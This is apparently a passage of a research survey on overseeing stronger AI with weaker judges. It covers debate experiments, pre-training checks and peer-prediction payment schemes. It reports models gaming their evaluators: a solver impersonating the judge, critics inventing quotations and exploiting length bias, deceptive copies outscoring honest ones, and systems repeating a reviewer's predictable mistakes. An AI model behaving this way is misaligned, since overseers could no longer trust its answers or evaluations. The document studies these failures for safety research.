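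Measured on problems outside the training set, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with Bob and 77.3% with the real answers. Bob therefore closed a little under half of the gap between training on a weak judge's opinion and training on the truth:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the published statistics imply. The evidence comes from four training runs with Bob, which had different settings, and three without him. The calculation also treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the result look more certain than it is.

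After the peak, Alice's reward without Bob kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to add comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers a developer couldn't see the peak and wouldn't know when to stop training.

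To follow the judge's performance, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. Suppose the judge accepts $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right answers and $d$ wrong ones. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The judge who accepted 60 of 70 sound heart studies and rejected 20 of 30 flawed ones would have an MCC of 1,100/2,100, or 0.52. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when Alice trained alone but stayed stable for much longer when she trained against Bob.

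Rewards affected behaviour more than instructions did. In most runs, Bob's instructions told him to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but confirming a correct solution earned him almost no reward, and by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Instructions to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour. Rewards could also override harmful instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned in training to ignore this and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. However, an instruction is easy to unlearn, so this result is only weak evidence about a model that has acquired a habit of deception in earlier training.

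In the same experiment, Alice's rewards from the judge carried over to new problems more fully than rewards based on the real answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest this happened because a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, tricks that a model learns on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect its behaviour on all the others.

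### How critics learned to exploit the judge

Bob's success depended on limiting his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he soon won on almost every problem, whether Alice was right or not, because he had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of judge hacking by default, unless the rules restrain the players.

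A word limit can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a difficult point. The critic might need 100 words just to describe how the heart study measures frailty before saying what is wrong with that measure.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time, also using mathematics problems and a weaker judge. There too, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. Some critics called a solution correct in their first turn and wrong in their last, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

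A solver could improve even under such a judge. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution is then four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training still favours solving the problem correctly. The verdicts would be of little use, though, because a ministry that relied on them to decide which heart studies to accept would reject four out of five sound ones.

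Several differences might explain why one critic became harmful and the other did not. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of their problems before training began. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that reports only real errors can win at most 5% of debates before an accurate judge, so nearly all of its possible gains come from attacking correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues' problems were harder, so Bob had many real errors to find. Bob's critiques were also short, and the judge worked through each solution step by step.

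Speaking order probably isn't the whole explanation, because Bob also spoke last in the main experiment. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so a designer can't yet tell which of them protects a judge.

Even a well-behaved critic may have trouble persuading the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the real answers to reward Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by defending Alice or attacking her. Bob learned this only slowly, although he could learn to recognise correct solutions when rewarded for that alone. A developer may therefore need to improve the judge as well as the critic.

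### Looking for weaknesses before training

A failed training run is an expensive way to discover that a judge is easy to fool. The research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute in 2026 that doesn't involve training. A model writes many solutions to each problem, and the experimenters favour the ones that the judge scores highest, as training would. If they draw $n$ solutions at random from a pool of $N$, with repeats allowed, and keep the one with the best score, the probability of keeping the solution ranked $k$-th from the bottom is

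$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

Suppose 30 of 50 solutions are right, but the judge's five favourites are all wrong. A solution picked at random is right 60% of the time. If the judge instead picks the one it likes best from ten random draws, it picks one of its five favourites with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, so its pick is right at most 35% of the time. A developer who saw accuracy fall like this would have reason to think that training against this judge is likely to make the model worse.

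Arcadia Alignment ran this test on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker model as the judge. On the programming problems, favouring the judge's preferred solutions raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. A rebuttal from the solver helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but made results worse on the proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

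The group then also favoured the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion of the solver. This made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from having an ordinary critic. That seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' early runs, in which a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than having no critic.

The two results may be compatible. Choosing among 50 solutions can only reveal tricks that the model already uses now and then, whereas training can turn a very rare trick into a habit, as it did with Alice's impersonations. An ordinary critic may be good enough to handle the tricks the model already uses but unprepared for those that training reinforces. The problems may also have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter, or too few to detect a small effect.

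The test is therefore better at detecting a bad judge than at confirming that a judge is good. The solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 in computing per problem, and the judge had to give a one-word verdict without reasoning first, which made it less like the judge a developer would use in training.

### What happens as the gap grows

Kenton and colleagues made their judge much weaker by removing its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. When Alice trained alone, she exploited this judge even faster than before. Bob's critiques slowed the decline in her accuracy, and letting Alice rebut them slowed it further. With both critiques and rebuttals, her accuracy was nearly as high as it had been against Bob under the normal judge. Rebuttals had made no difference with the normal judge, so they may be worth adding mainly when the judge is very weak.

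The arguments got worse. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and she replied in capital letters with her own accusations. Alice still became better at mathematics, but the result is disappointing if the goal is honest arguments as well as correct answers.

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of the gap more generally. At a gap of 400 Elo points, their estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game in which players look for a hidden killer, 10.0% for finding deliberate backdoors in computer code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. Debate's rate is the highest because a judge who picks a debater at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100, 51.7% comes to about 3. As the gap widens, the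 estimated success rate for debate settles near 50%.

The estimate also assumes that debaters stay about equally persuasive as they become more capable, but these debaters were not trained to debate. Critics like Bob show that training can quickly make a debater much better at winning. On one set of yes-or-no questions, judges with greater general ability also did little better than weaker ones.

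The judge's own ability may matter at least as much as the gap. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems using only a judge's approval, with no critic. A judge with seven billion parameters accepted a solution that correctly listed 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Weaker judges were fooled more often. Under a judge with three billion parameters, the share of the smallest model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Under the larger judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

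If the gap determined when a judge fails, a judge with a bigger lead over the model should fail later. In two comparisons Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the bigger lead failed sooner. But the experiment covered only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged. A developer shouldn't trust a judge just because it is bigger than the model in training, though the experiment doesn't show that a large gap is harmless.

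*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends that a judge commit to its own answer before looking at the model's. This protects against a fluent mistake like the one about the pictures, since a judge that has already worked out 41 won't easily accept 31. It offers less protection as the gap between judge and model grows, because a judge that can't solve the problem has no reliable answer to commit to. Such a judge needs a critic, or an argument broken into parts small enough for it to check.

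### Checks to run before relying on debate

All of these tests need questions with known answers. For heart studies, the ministry could use older studies whose conclusions large trials later confirmed or overturned, and sound studies with errors added. The models may remember the trials, and added errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so it would be best to use both kinds of study. The ministry should keep these studies out of the training data and repeat the tests on them regularly during training.

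Before researchers test debate on a set of problems, they need to check that its answers are labeled correctly. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports earlier experiments on programming, logic and mathematics, in which the researchers abandoned several sets of problems because the labels marking answers as right or wrong were often incorrect. They set others aside because the models already solved nearly every problem, which left little for debate to improve.

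A debate protocol that passes tests on mathematics could still fail on questions of judgement. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when a question has no definite answer.

| Check | How to carry it out | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Are the test questions suitable? | Have experts review a sample of the answers, and let the judge try the questions alone | Many "mistakes" by the judge turn out to be errors in the answer key, or the judge already gets nearly everything right |
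| Does debate add anything? | Compare it with a coin toss, with the judge alone, and with a consultant who defends its own answer | Debate beats only a consultant who has to lie, or helps only when the judge can't see the source material |
| Does the critic know more than the judge? | Have each of them separately mark the same answers right or wrong | The critic's macro-F1 is no higher than the judge's |
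| Does the judge check what the critic says? | Insert false criticisms of correct answers, and read the judge's reasoning | The judge repeats the false criticisms, or does less checking of its own than it did without a critic |
| Is the judge easy to exploit? | Before training, favour the solutions that the judge scores highest | The solver's win rate rises while its accuracy falls |
| Is the solver exploiting the judge? | During training, track how many wrong answers the judge accepts | Rewards and acceptance of wrong answers rise together, or solutions begin to contain remarks addressed to the judge |
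| Is the critic exploiting the judge? | Track how many correct answers the judge rejects, and the length and tone of the critiques | The critic wins almost every debate, stops conceding, invents quotations or saves its attack for the last turn |
| Do the gains last? | Continue a trial run well past the point of highest accuracy | Accuracy on the known answers falls while the solver's reward keeps rising |
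| Will debate survive a larger gap? | Repeat the tests with weaker judges and stronger debaters | The judge's accuracy approaches a coin toss, or its MCC falls faster with each step |

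## Scoring answers that nobody can check

A ministry can test a judge only on questions whose answers it already knows. Some questions have answers that nobody can check, such as whether it was reasonable to leave out patients over 85. Peer prediction can reward answers to these questions by comparing each person's report with someone else's.

### Paying a report for what it predicts

The simplest way to score answers by comparison is to pay two people whenever they agree, but this can encourage them to hide unusual findings. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one satisfies 45%. A buyer who had a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, so a buyer who is paid for agreement does best by claiming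 to be satisfied too.

Miller and colleagues instead pay the buyer for how well the report predicts another buyer's review. A central office first estimates how buyers' experiences are correlated, for example from past reviews. It then turns the buyer's report into a forecast of another buyer's review. When that review arrives, the office scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule and pays the buyer the score. After a bad report, the office forecasts a 54% chance that the other buyer will be satisfied, and after a good report, 71%. A dissatisfied buyer also believes the chance is 54%, so an honest report produces the forecast the buyer would have made. Under the logarithmic score, the honest report earns −0.69 on average, compared with −0.75 for a lie. The buyer doesn't have to calculate anything but has to trust the office's calculations.

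The same method works for verdicts on heart studies. In the earlier example, where half of all studies are sound and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, two honest reviewers agree with probability 0.68. If a reviewer reports a flaw, the ministry forecasts a 68% chance that the next reviewer will report one too. A reviewer who really has found a flaw can expect these scores:

$$\text{honest: } 0.68\ln 0.68 + 0.32\ln 0.32 \approx -0.63$$

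$$\text{lying: } 0.68\ln 0.32 + 0.32\ln 0.68 \approx -0.90$$

Honesty is therefore the best response to an honest colleague. The ministry can also make reading the study worthwhile by scaling up the scores. A reviewer who says "sound" without opening the study averages −0.76, about 0.14 less than one who reads it. If reading a study takes effort worth 10 units, multiplying every score by about 74 makes up for that effort. Miller and colleagues use the same multiplication to outweigh a conflict of interest, provided the designer can put an upper limit on what the reviewer stands to gain from a false report.

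### An equilibrium that pays more than honesty

The earlier problem with rewards for matching comes back if both reviewers call every study sound without opening it. The ministry still assumes that they are honest, so it forecasts a 68% chance that they agree. They always do, so each reviewer earns $\ln 0.68 \approx -0.39$ per study, which is better than the −0.63 for honest work. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because a lone report of a flaw would earn $\ln 0.32 \approx -1.14$.

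Changing the payments can't remove this problem if there are only two reviewers, one yes-or-no question and no information beyond their answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that every such scheme with an honest equilibrium also has an uninformative one that pays more. Shnayder and colleagues worry that payments could lead people who would otherwise have been honest to answer strategically. Experiments with people have produced conflicting results on how often this happens. The risk is probably greater in AI training, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns more and always answering "sound" is easy to learn.

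To use this payment, the ministry also needs to know how reviewers' verdicts are correlated. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this requirement. A designer can ask people to give their own answers and predict each other's, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or can give each person several similar tasks. Using several tasks can also make honest answers earn more than uninformative agreement.

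### Comparing verdicts on several studies

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) rewards reviewers for agreeing, but subtracts the agreement they would reach without reading anything. In a simple version of the method, two reviewers each judge several studies, and the ministry secretly picks one that both have judged. They earn a point if they agree about it and lose a point if one reviewer's verdict on a second study matches the other's verdict on a third. Honest reviewers agree about the same study 68% of the time and about different studies 50% of the time, so they average 0.18 points. Reviewers who always say "sound" agree every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

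Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is then the best-paid equilibrium, even if some reviewers are more able than others. They assume yes-or-no questions, reviewers who are right at least half the time, and tasks that look alike in advance. They also show that honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance, however small, that each study's reviewers will include a trusted person, even if the ministry doesn't know who that person is.

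With more than two possible answers, reviewers may gain by blurring the differences between them. Suppose they grade studies as sound, slightly flawed or badly flawed, and that two honest reviewers give each combination of grades with these probabilities:

| First reviewer's grade | Second says sound | Second says slightly flawed | Second says badly flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 24% | 14% | 2% |
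| Slightly flawed | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Badly flawed | 2% | 4% | 24% |

Two honest reviewers agree about the same study 60% of the time and about different studies 34% of the time, so their average score is the difference, 0.26 points. If both call slightly flawed studies sound, those rates rise to 88% and 58%, and their average score rises to 0.30.

Shnayder and colleagues fix this with a rule they call correlated agreement. It counts two grades as a match if one reviewer is more likely than usual to give the second when the other gives the first. In the table, "sound" and "slightly flawed" occur together 14% of the time, compared with 12% if the grades were unrelated, so they count as a match. Honest reviewers then earn 0.30, but they would earn the same if they blurred these two grades, so the rule gives them no reason to tell a sound study from a slightly flawed one.

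This is a common problem in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other's work on 104 questions. The condition under which plain agreement works held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. On roughly half of all the questions, correlated agreement could not distinguish between some of the grades. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) points out that the designer also has to know whether each pair of answers tends to occur together. Otherwise, the designer has to estimate this from a large number of tasks.

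### A payment that makes honesty dominant

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that requires no such knowledge and only twice as many tasks as there are possible answers. For verdicts of sound or flawed, four studies are enough. The ministry divides them into two pairs and calculates for each pair

$$D = n_{ss}\,n_{ff} - n_{sf}\,n_{fs}$$

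where $n_{sf}$, for example, is the number of studies that the first reviewer called sound and the second called flawed. Each reviewer's payment is the $D$ from one pair multiplied by the $D$ from the other. If the reviewers agree that one study in a pair is sound and the other flawed, $D$ is 1. If they disagree about both studies, in opposite directions, it is −1. In all other cases it is 0, so reviewers who always say "sound" earn nothing.

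The formula for $D$ is the determinant of a small table of counts, and determinants have a convenient property. If a reviewer distorts the verdicts, the average $D$ shrinks by a factor that depends only on that reviewer's own distortion. The factor is the chance of saying "sound" after finding a study sound, minus the chance of saying "sound" after finding it flawed. A reviewer who covers up half of the flawed studies has a factor of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Since the payment multiplies two values of $D$, this reviewer earns a quarter of the honest amount. The factor can never be above 1 or below −1, so no distortion beats honesty, whatever the colleague does. (Someone who reverses every verdict has a factor of −1 and earns exactly as much as an honest reviewer.)

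However, the payment is very noisy. With the 80% reviewers, it averages 0.032 with a standard deviation of about 0.28. It would take about 300 batches of four studies for the average payment for honest work to be two standard errors above zero. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) examines how quickly such noise falls as the number of tasks grows.

The table gives the average payments for the 80% reviewers under each method. Payments can be meaningfully compared only within a column, because a designer can rescale any payment.

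| What the two reviewers do | Miller and colleagues' logarithmic score | Agreement minus blind agreement | Kong's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | −0.63 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| One is honest, the other reverses every verdict | −0.90 | −0.18 | 0.032 |
| One is honest, the other always says "sound" | −0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always say "sound" | −0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Both call a study sound if it is over 20 pages long, as half are | −0.39 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

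The last row shows a weakness that all three methods share. Shnayder and colleagues warn that students might grade essays by length instead of quality, because length takes less effort to judge and produces more agreement. Even Kong's payment doesn't prevent this, because it makes honesty the dominant strategy only for reporting a given observation, and these students have changed what they observe.

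The proofs also assume that all tasks look alike in advance and, in Kong's case, that each person uses the same strategy on every task. These assumptions are reasonable for students grading a pile of essays, but an AI system might recognise which studies came from a particular company and misreport only those.

Length is an easy shortcut to notice, and a designer who knows about a shortcut can try to stop rewarding it. Lu, Xu and colleagues do this for written reviews in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. A language model predicts one review from another, so the designer needs neither multiple-choice answers nor many similar tasks. In one version, a review of a paper earns a reward only for improving the model's prediction of another review beyond what the paper's abstract allows. On papers from a machine-learning conference, this version scored human reviews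 highest, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's.

### Scoring language models against each other

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to the evaluation and training of language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source, whose answer the round evaluates, and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source's score is

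$$\log P(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log P(\text{target})$$

Each participant takes each role in turn without knowing which role it has. The expert never has to decide who is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

Suppose the expert gives a 50% chance that the target will call a heart study flawed, and raises this to 68% after reading that the source found a flaw. If the target does call it flawed, the source scores $\log_2(0.68/0.5) \approx 0.44$ bits. If not, it scores $\log_2(0.32/0.5) \approx -0.64$ bits. The average, about 0.10 bits, is the mutual information between the two reports, a standard measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that no fixed number of tasks gives an exact unbiased estimate of mutual information. Qiu and colleagues avoid estimating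 it from many tasks by having the expert supply the probabilities.

The subtraction also removes the reward for empty agreement, if the expert's predictions reflect how the participants behave. When all participants always say "sound", such an expert predicts "sound" with certainty with or without the source's answer, so everyone scores zero. But an expert that still predicted as if reports were honest would award 0.44 bits every time, more than four times the average for honest work. Qiu and colleagues did not train their experts, but showed them a few earlier questions with both participants' answers, which could give an expert some information about how the participants behave.

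If all the participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, honest answers and honest predictions provably form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a basic result from information theory. According to this inequality, altering a message can't make it more informative about anything else, so a participant can't raise its average score by altering its honest answer.

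Models that learned from different data won't share the same beliefs. For this case, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium in a large enough group, if the beliefs of participants and experts are drawn at random from the same population. With $n$ participants and $m$ experts, the condition is

$$m, n \ge \frac{16B}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{B}{\varepsilon} + \frac{|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

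Here $B$ limits how much beliefs can vary and how strongly answers can be related, $\varepsilon$ is the most anyone could gain by being dishonest, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $|A|$ is the number of possible answers. With $B = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and two possible answers, the formula requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,000 characters, it requires more than 1.5 million of each. Such formulas usually greatly overstate the numbers needed, but the training experiment used only four participants and one expert, so the theorem can't be used to support its results. The theorem also doesn't show that the honest equilibrium gives participants higher rewards than other equilibria.

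### Training a model with a much weaker expert

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, answered questions on 85 subjects, and an expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training on ratings from an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

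This is an impressive result for such a small expert, but the conditions were favourable. Three of the four participants had no instructions to deceive. The scores also came from before training began, so the model couldn't try new tricks and learn which ones the expert rewarded. Kenton and colleagues' "Alice" had that opportunity, and her impersonations of the judge became common only as training went on.

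Qiu and colleagues also tested how the capability gap affects the scores, using honest and deceptive copies of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters. They measured how well scores from experts of different sizes predicted which copy was honest. An ordinary AI judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction detected deception better as the gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The same trend appeared with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

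The proposed explanation is that a strong expert can often work out the answer itself, so it needs little help to predict the target. A weak expert relies more on the source, so an honest source improves its prediction a great deal, while a deceptive one worsens it and gets a low score. If this holds up, peer prediction has a rare advantage over debate, where a weaker judge usually makes the verdict less reliable.

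### When deception scored higher

Other results in the same paper are less encouraging. In one test, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest copies, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

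For this smaller expert, Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. An equilibrium depends on this comparison. Honesty had the advantage overall on this measure, even when most of the other participants were deceptive. But the training method ranks different participants' answers to the same question, so the model could still learn to imitate a deceptive majority if that majority scored higher.

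Higher scores also didn't always go to correct answers. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores and whether answers were correct, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation with peer prediction scores | Correlation with an ordinary judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
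| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones. A designer who switched to a larger expert to improve the scoring could therefore end up rewarding wrong answers over right ones. All the correlations are small, partly because the correlation between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome is usually low.

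The size of the gap between the expert and the participants doesn't fully explain when the method works. In a test with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.36 billion parameters and the participants had 3 billion. The share was 44% when the expert had 3 billion and the participants had 7 billion. It was highest, at 81%, when the expert had 7 billion and the participants had 1.5 billion. A designer would have to test several experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

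Even that may not be enough, because the scores worked much better in some subjects than others. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the correlation between them was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models' beliefs differ more outside the sciences. This is awkward for the ministry, because asking whether it was reasonable to leave out patients over 85 is more like asking a humanities question than a physics one. An expert that passed its tests on mathematics might be useless on such a question.

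### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no expert. One model answers a question, and several others, built on different base models, label the answer correct or incorrect. Kong's determinant payment rule scores each labeller against each of the others, and the labeller's reward is the sum of those scores. An algorithm then makes each labeller more likely to give the kinds of labels that brought higher rewards, without retraining the underlying model. The answering model is asked for either a correct or an incorrect answer, and gets a reward when the majority's label matches the request.

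On several sets of exam questions, Chen and colleagues report accuracy more than 10% higher than with existing methods. With their method, models with 7 billion parameters could match or beat much larger ones, such as one with 65 billion. They also prove that the labellers' behaviour converges to an honest equilibrium over repeated rounds, which goes further than Qiu and colleagues' theorems.

However, the method builds in much of the honesty by keeping every model's behaviour close to a reference policy, such as truthful reporting. Some such restriction is necessary because the determinant payment can't distinguish honest labellers from ones that reverse every label. The method may therefore be better at keeping honest models honest than at correcting dishonest ones. It also rewards the answering model for satisfying the majority of labellers, so the model will learn to repeat any mistake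 that most of them share.

### Knowledge that no peer shares

Mutual information also limits what peer prediction can reward. Suppose the AI system finds a bug on line 2,310 of the heart study that no other participant would ever find. Let $X$ be everything in its report that the others might also notice, $Z$ the bug, and $T$ the target's report. The average score for reporting both is

$$I(X,Z;T) = I(X;T) + I(Z;T \mid X) = I(X;T)$$

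The term $I(Z;T \mid X)$ is zero because the person writing the report doesn't know about the bug, so learning of it doesn't help an expert that has already read $X$ predict the report. Mentioning the bug therefore doesn't raise the AI system's score, and the score doesn't reinforce the habits that led the system to find it. In a debate, by contrast, one side can win by pointing out a flaw that only it noticed, as long as the judge can verify the flaw.

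As an AI system becomes more capable than its peers, more of its knowledge will be of this kind. A developer could add equally capable peers that might find the same bug, but the ministry would then depend on those systems to be honest too.

### When repeating a mistake pays

A more capable AI system may also know what its peers will get wrong. Suppose the AI system is scored against a human reviewer who judges correctly 80% of the time, and it may report only "sound" or "flawed". The table gives the AI system's average score once it has learned how its reports relate to the reviewer's.

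| What the AI system reports | Average score in bits | How often the report is true |
|---|---|---|
| Its own verdict, if it is right 80% of the time | 0.10 | 80% |
| The truth, if it always knows it | 0.28 | 100% |
| The verdict it knows the reviewer will give | 1.00 | 80% |

Better knowledge of the truth raises the score from 0.10 to 0.28. But an AI system that can predict the reviewer's verdict scores more than three times as high by copying it, which makes its reports exactly as unreliable as the reviewer's.

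The incentive to report the reviewer's verdict instead of the truth is clearest when the reviewer's error is unrelated to the truth. Suppose the reviewer trusts any study from a famous company. Half of the studies come from such companies, and they are no more likely to be sound than the rest. The AI system knows both whether a study is sound and what the reviewer's verdict will be. If it reports whether the study is sound, the expert's prediction of the verdict stays at 50%, and the system scores $\log_2(0.5/0.5) = 0$ bits. If it reports the verdict instead, the prediction rises to 100%, and the system scores $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit.

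This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' theorems, because their model gives each participant a single private answer, which a dishonest participant can only transform into another one, for instance by always reversing it. The AI system here knows both the true verdict and the reviewer's mistake, and no transformation of the verdict would reveal the mistake. If its "answer" included both, the data processing inequality would apply again, but honesty would then mean reporting both, and a one-bit report can hold only one.

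Miller and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation. They discuss Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men", employees who have their own opinion of a plan and some idea of what the boss will think of it. No payment based on the boss's opinion can get these employees to report only their own. Miller and colleagues suggest asking about each relevant matter separately, so that the AI system could report both whether the study is sound and what the reviewer will conclude. That removes the conflict but doesn't reward the truth, because predicting the reviewer's verdict still earns the whole bit. Subtracting whatever the company's name predicts, as Lu and colleagues do with the abstract, would give every report a score of zero.

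Keeping the AI system from knowing whose report it has to predict helps more. Suppose the ministry will pick the target at random from five reviewers who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Even if the AI system can foresee all five verdicts, its best one-word report is the majority verdict, which is right 94% of the time. But if all five reviewers trust famous companies too much, they will make the same mistake, and the AI system will still score highest by repeating it.

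## Paying and combining human judges

People who judge AI debates also share biases, and their verdicts determine what the debaters learn. Two experiments from October 2026 measured how well people judge these debates and how easily presentation sways them.

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, so a debate could correct some people and mislead others.

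Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant that defended an assigned statement, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, but debaters might then learn to make judges confident.

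Panels of human judges were more accurate than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined separate verdicts and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, accuracy after the debate was 62.5%. They calculated these figures from verdicts they had already collected and haven't yet tested the method on new panels. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people discussed the debate and 62.2% afterwards. Voting didn't significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges.

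In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after each read one AI debate about it. The 68 debates were based on four stories. In 64 of the debates, the researchers slanted one side's presentation to appeal to one of four known biases. The slanted side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

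The slant moved verdicts towards the slanted side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, because far fewer judges saw each one. A randomly chosen slant might have less effect, since the researchers kept only debates in which the slant had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and training might produce a more effective slant.

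A shift of this size could make lying more successful than honesty, because arguing for the truth wins more often only if the judge picks the true side more than half the time. If a slant towards the false side had the same effect on Carro and colleagues' judges, their accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 49%, and lying would win slightly more often.

Only about 30% of judges who read a slanted debate correctly identified the slanted side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Checklists that direct attention to evidence might therefore help, although careful readers may simply be more likely both to cite evidence and to be right.

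Judges also seemed to favour whoever spoke first. The slanted side won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, and there were only four stories, so the first speaker may just have had the better case more often.

### Paying for answers that are more common than expected

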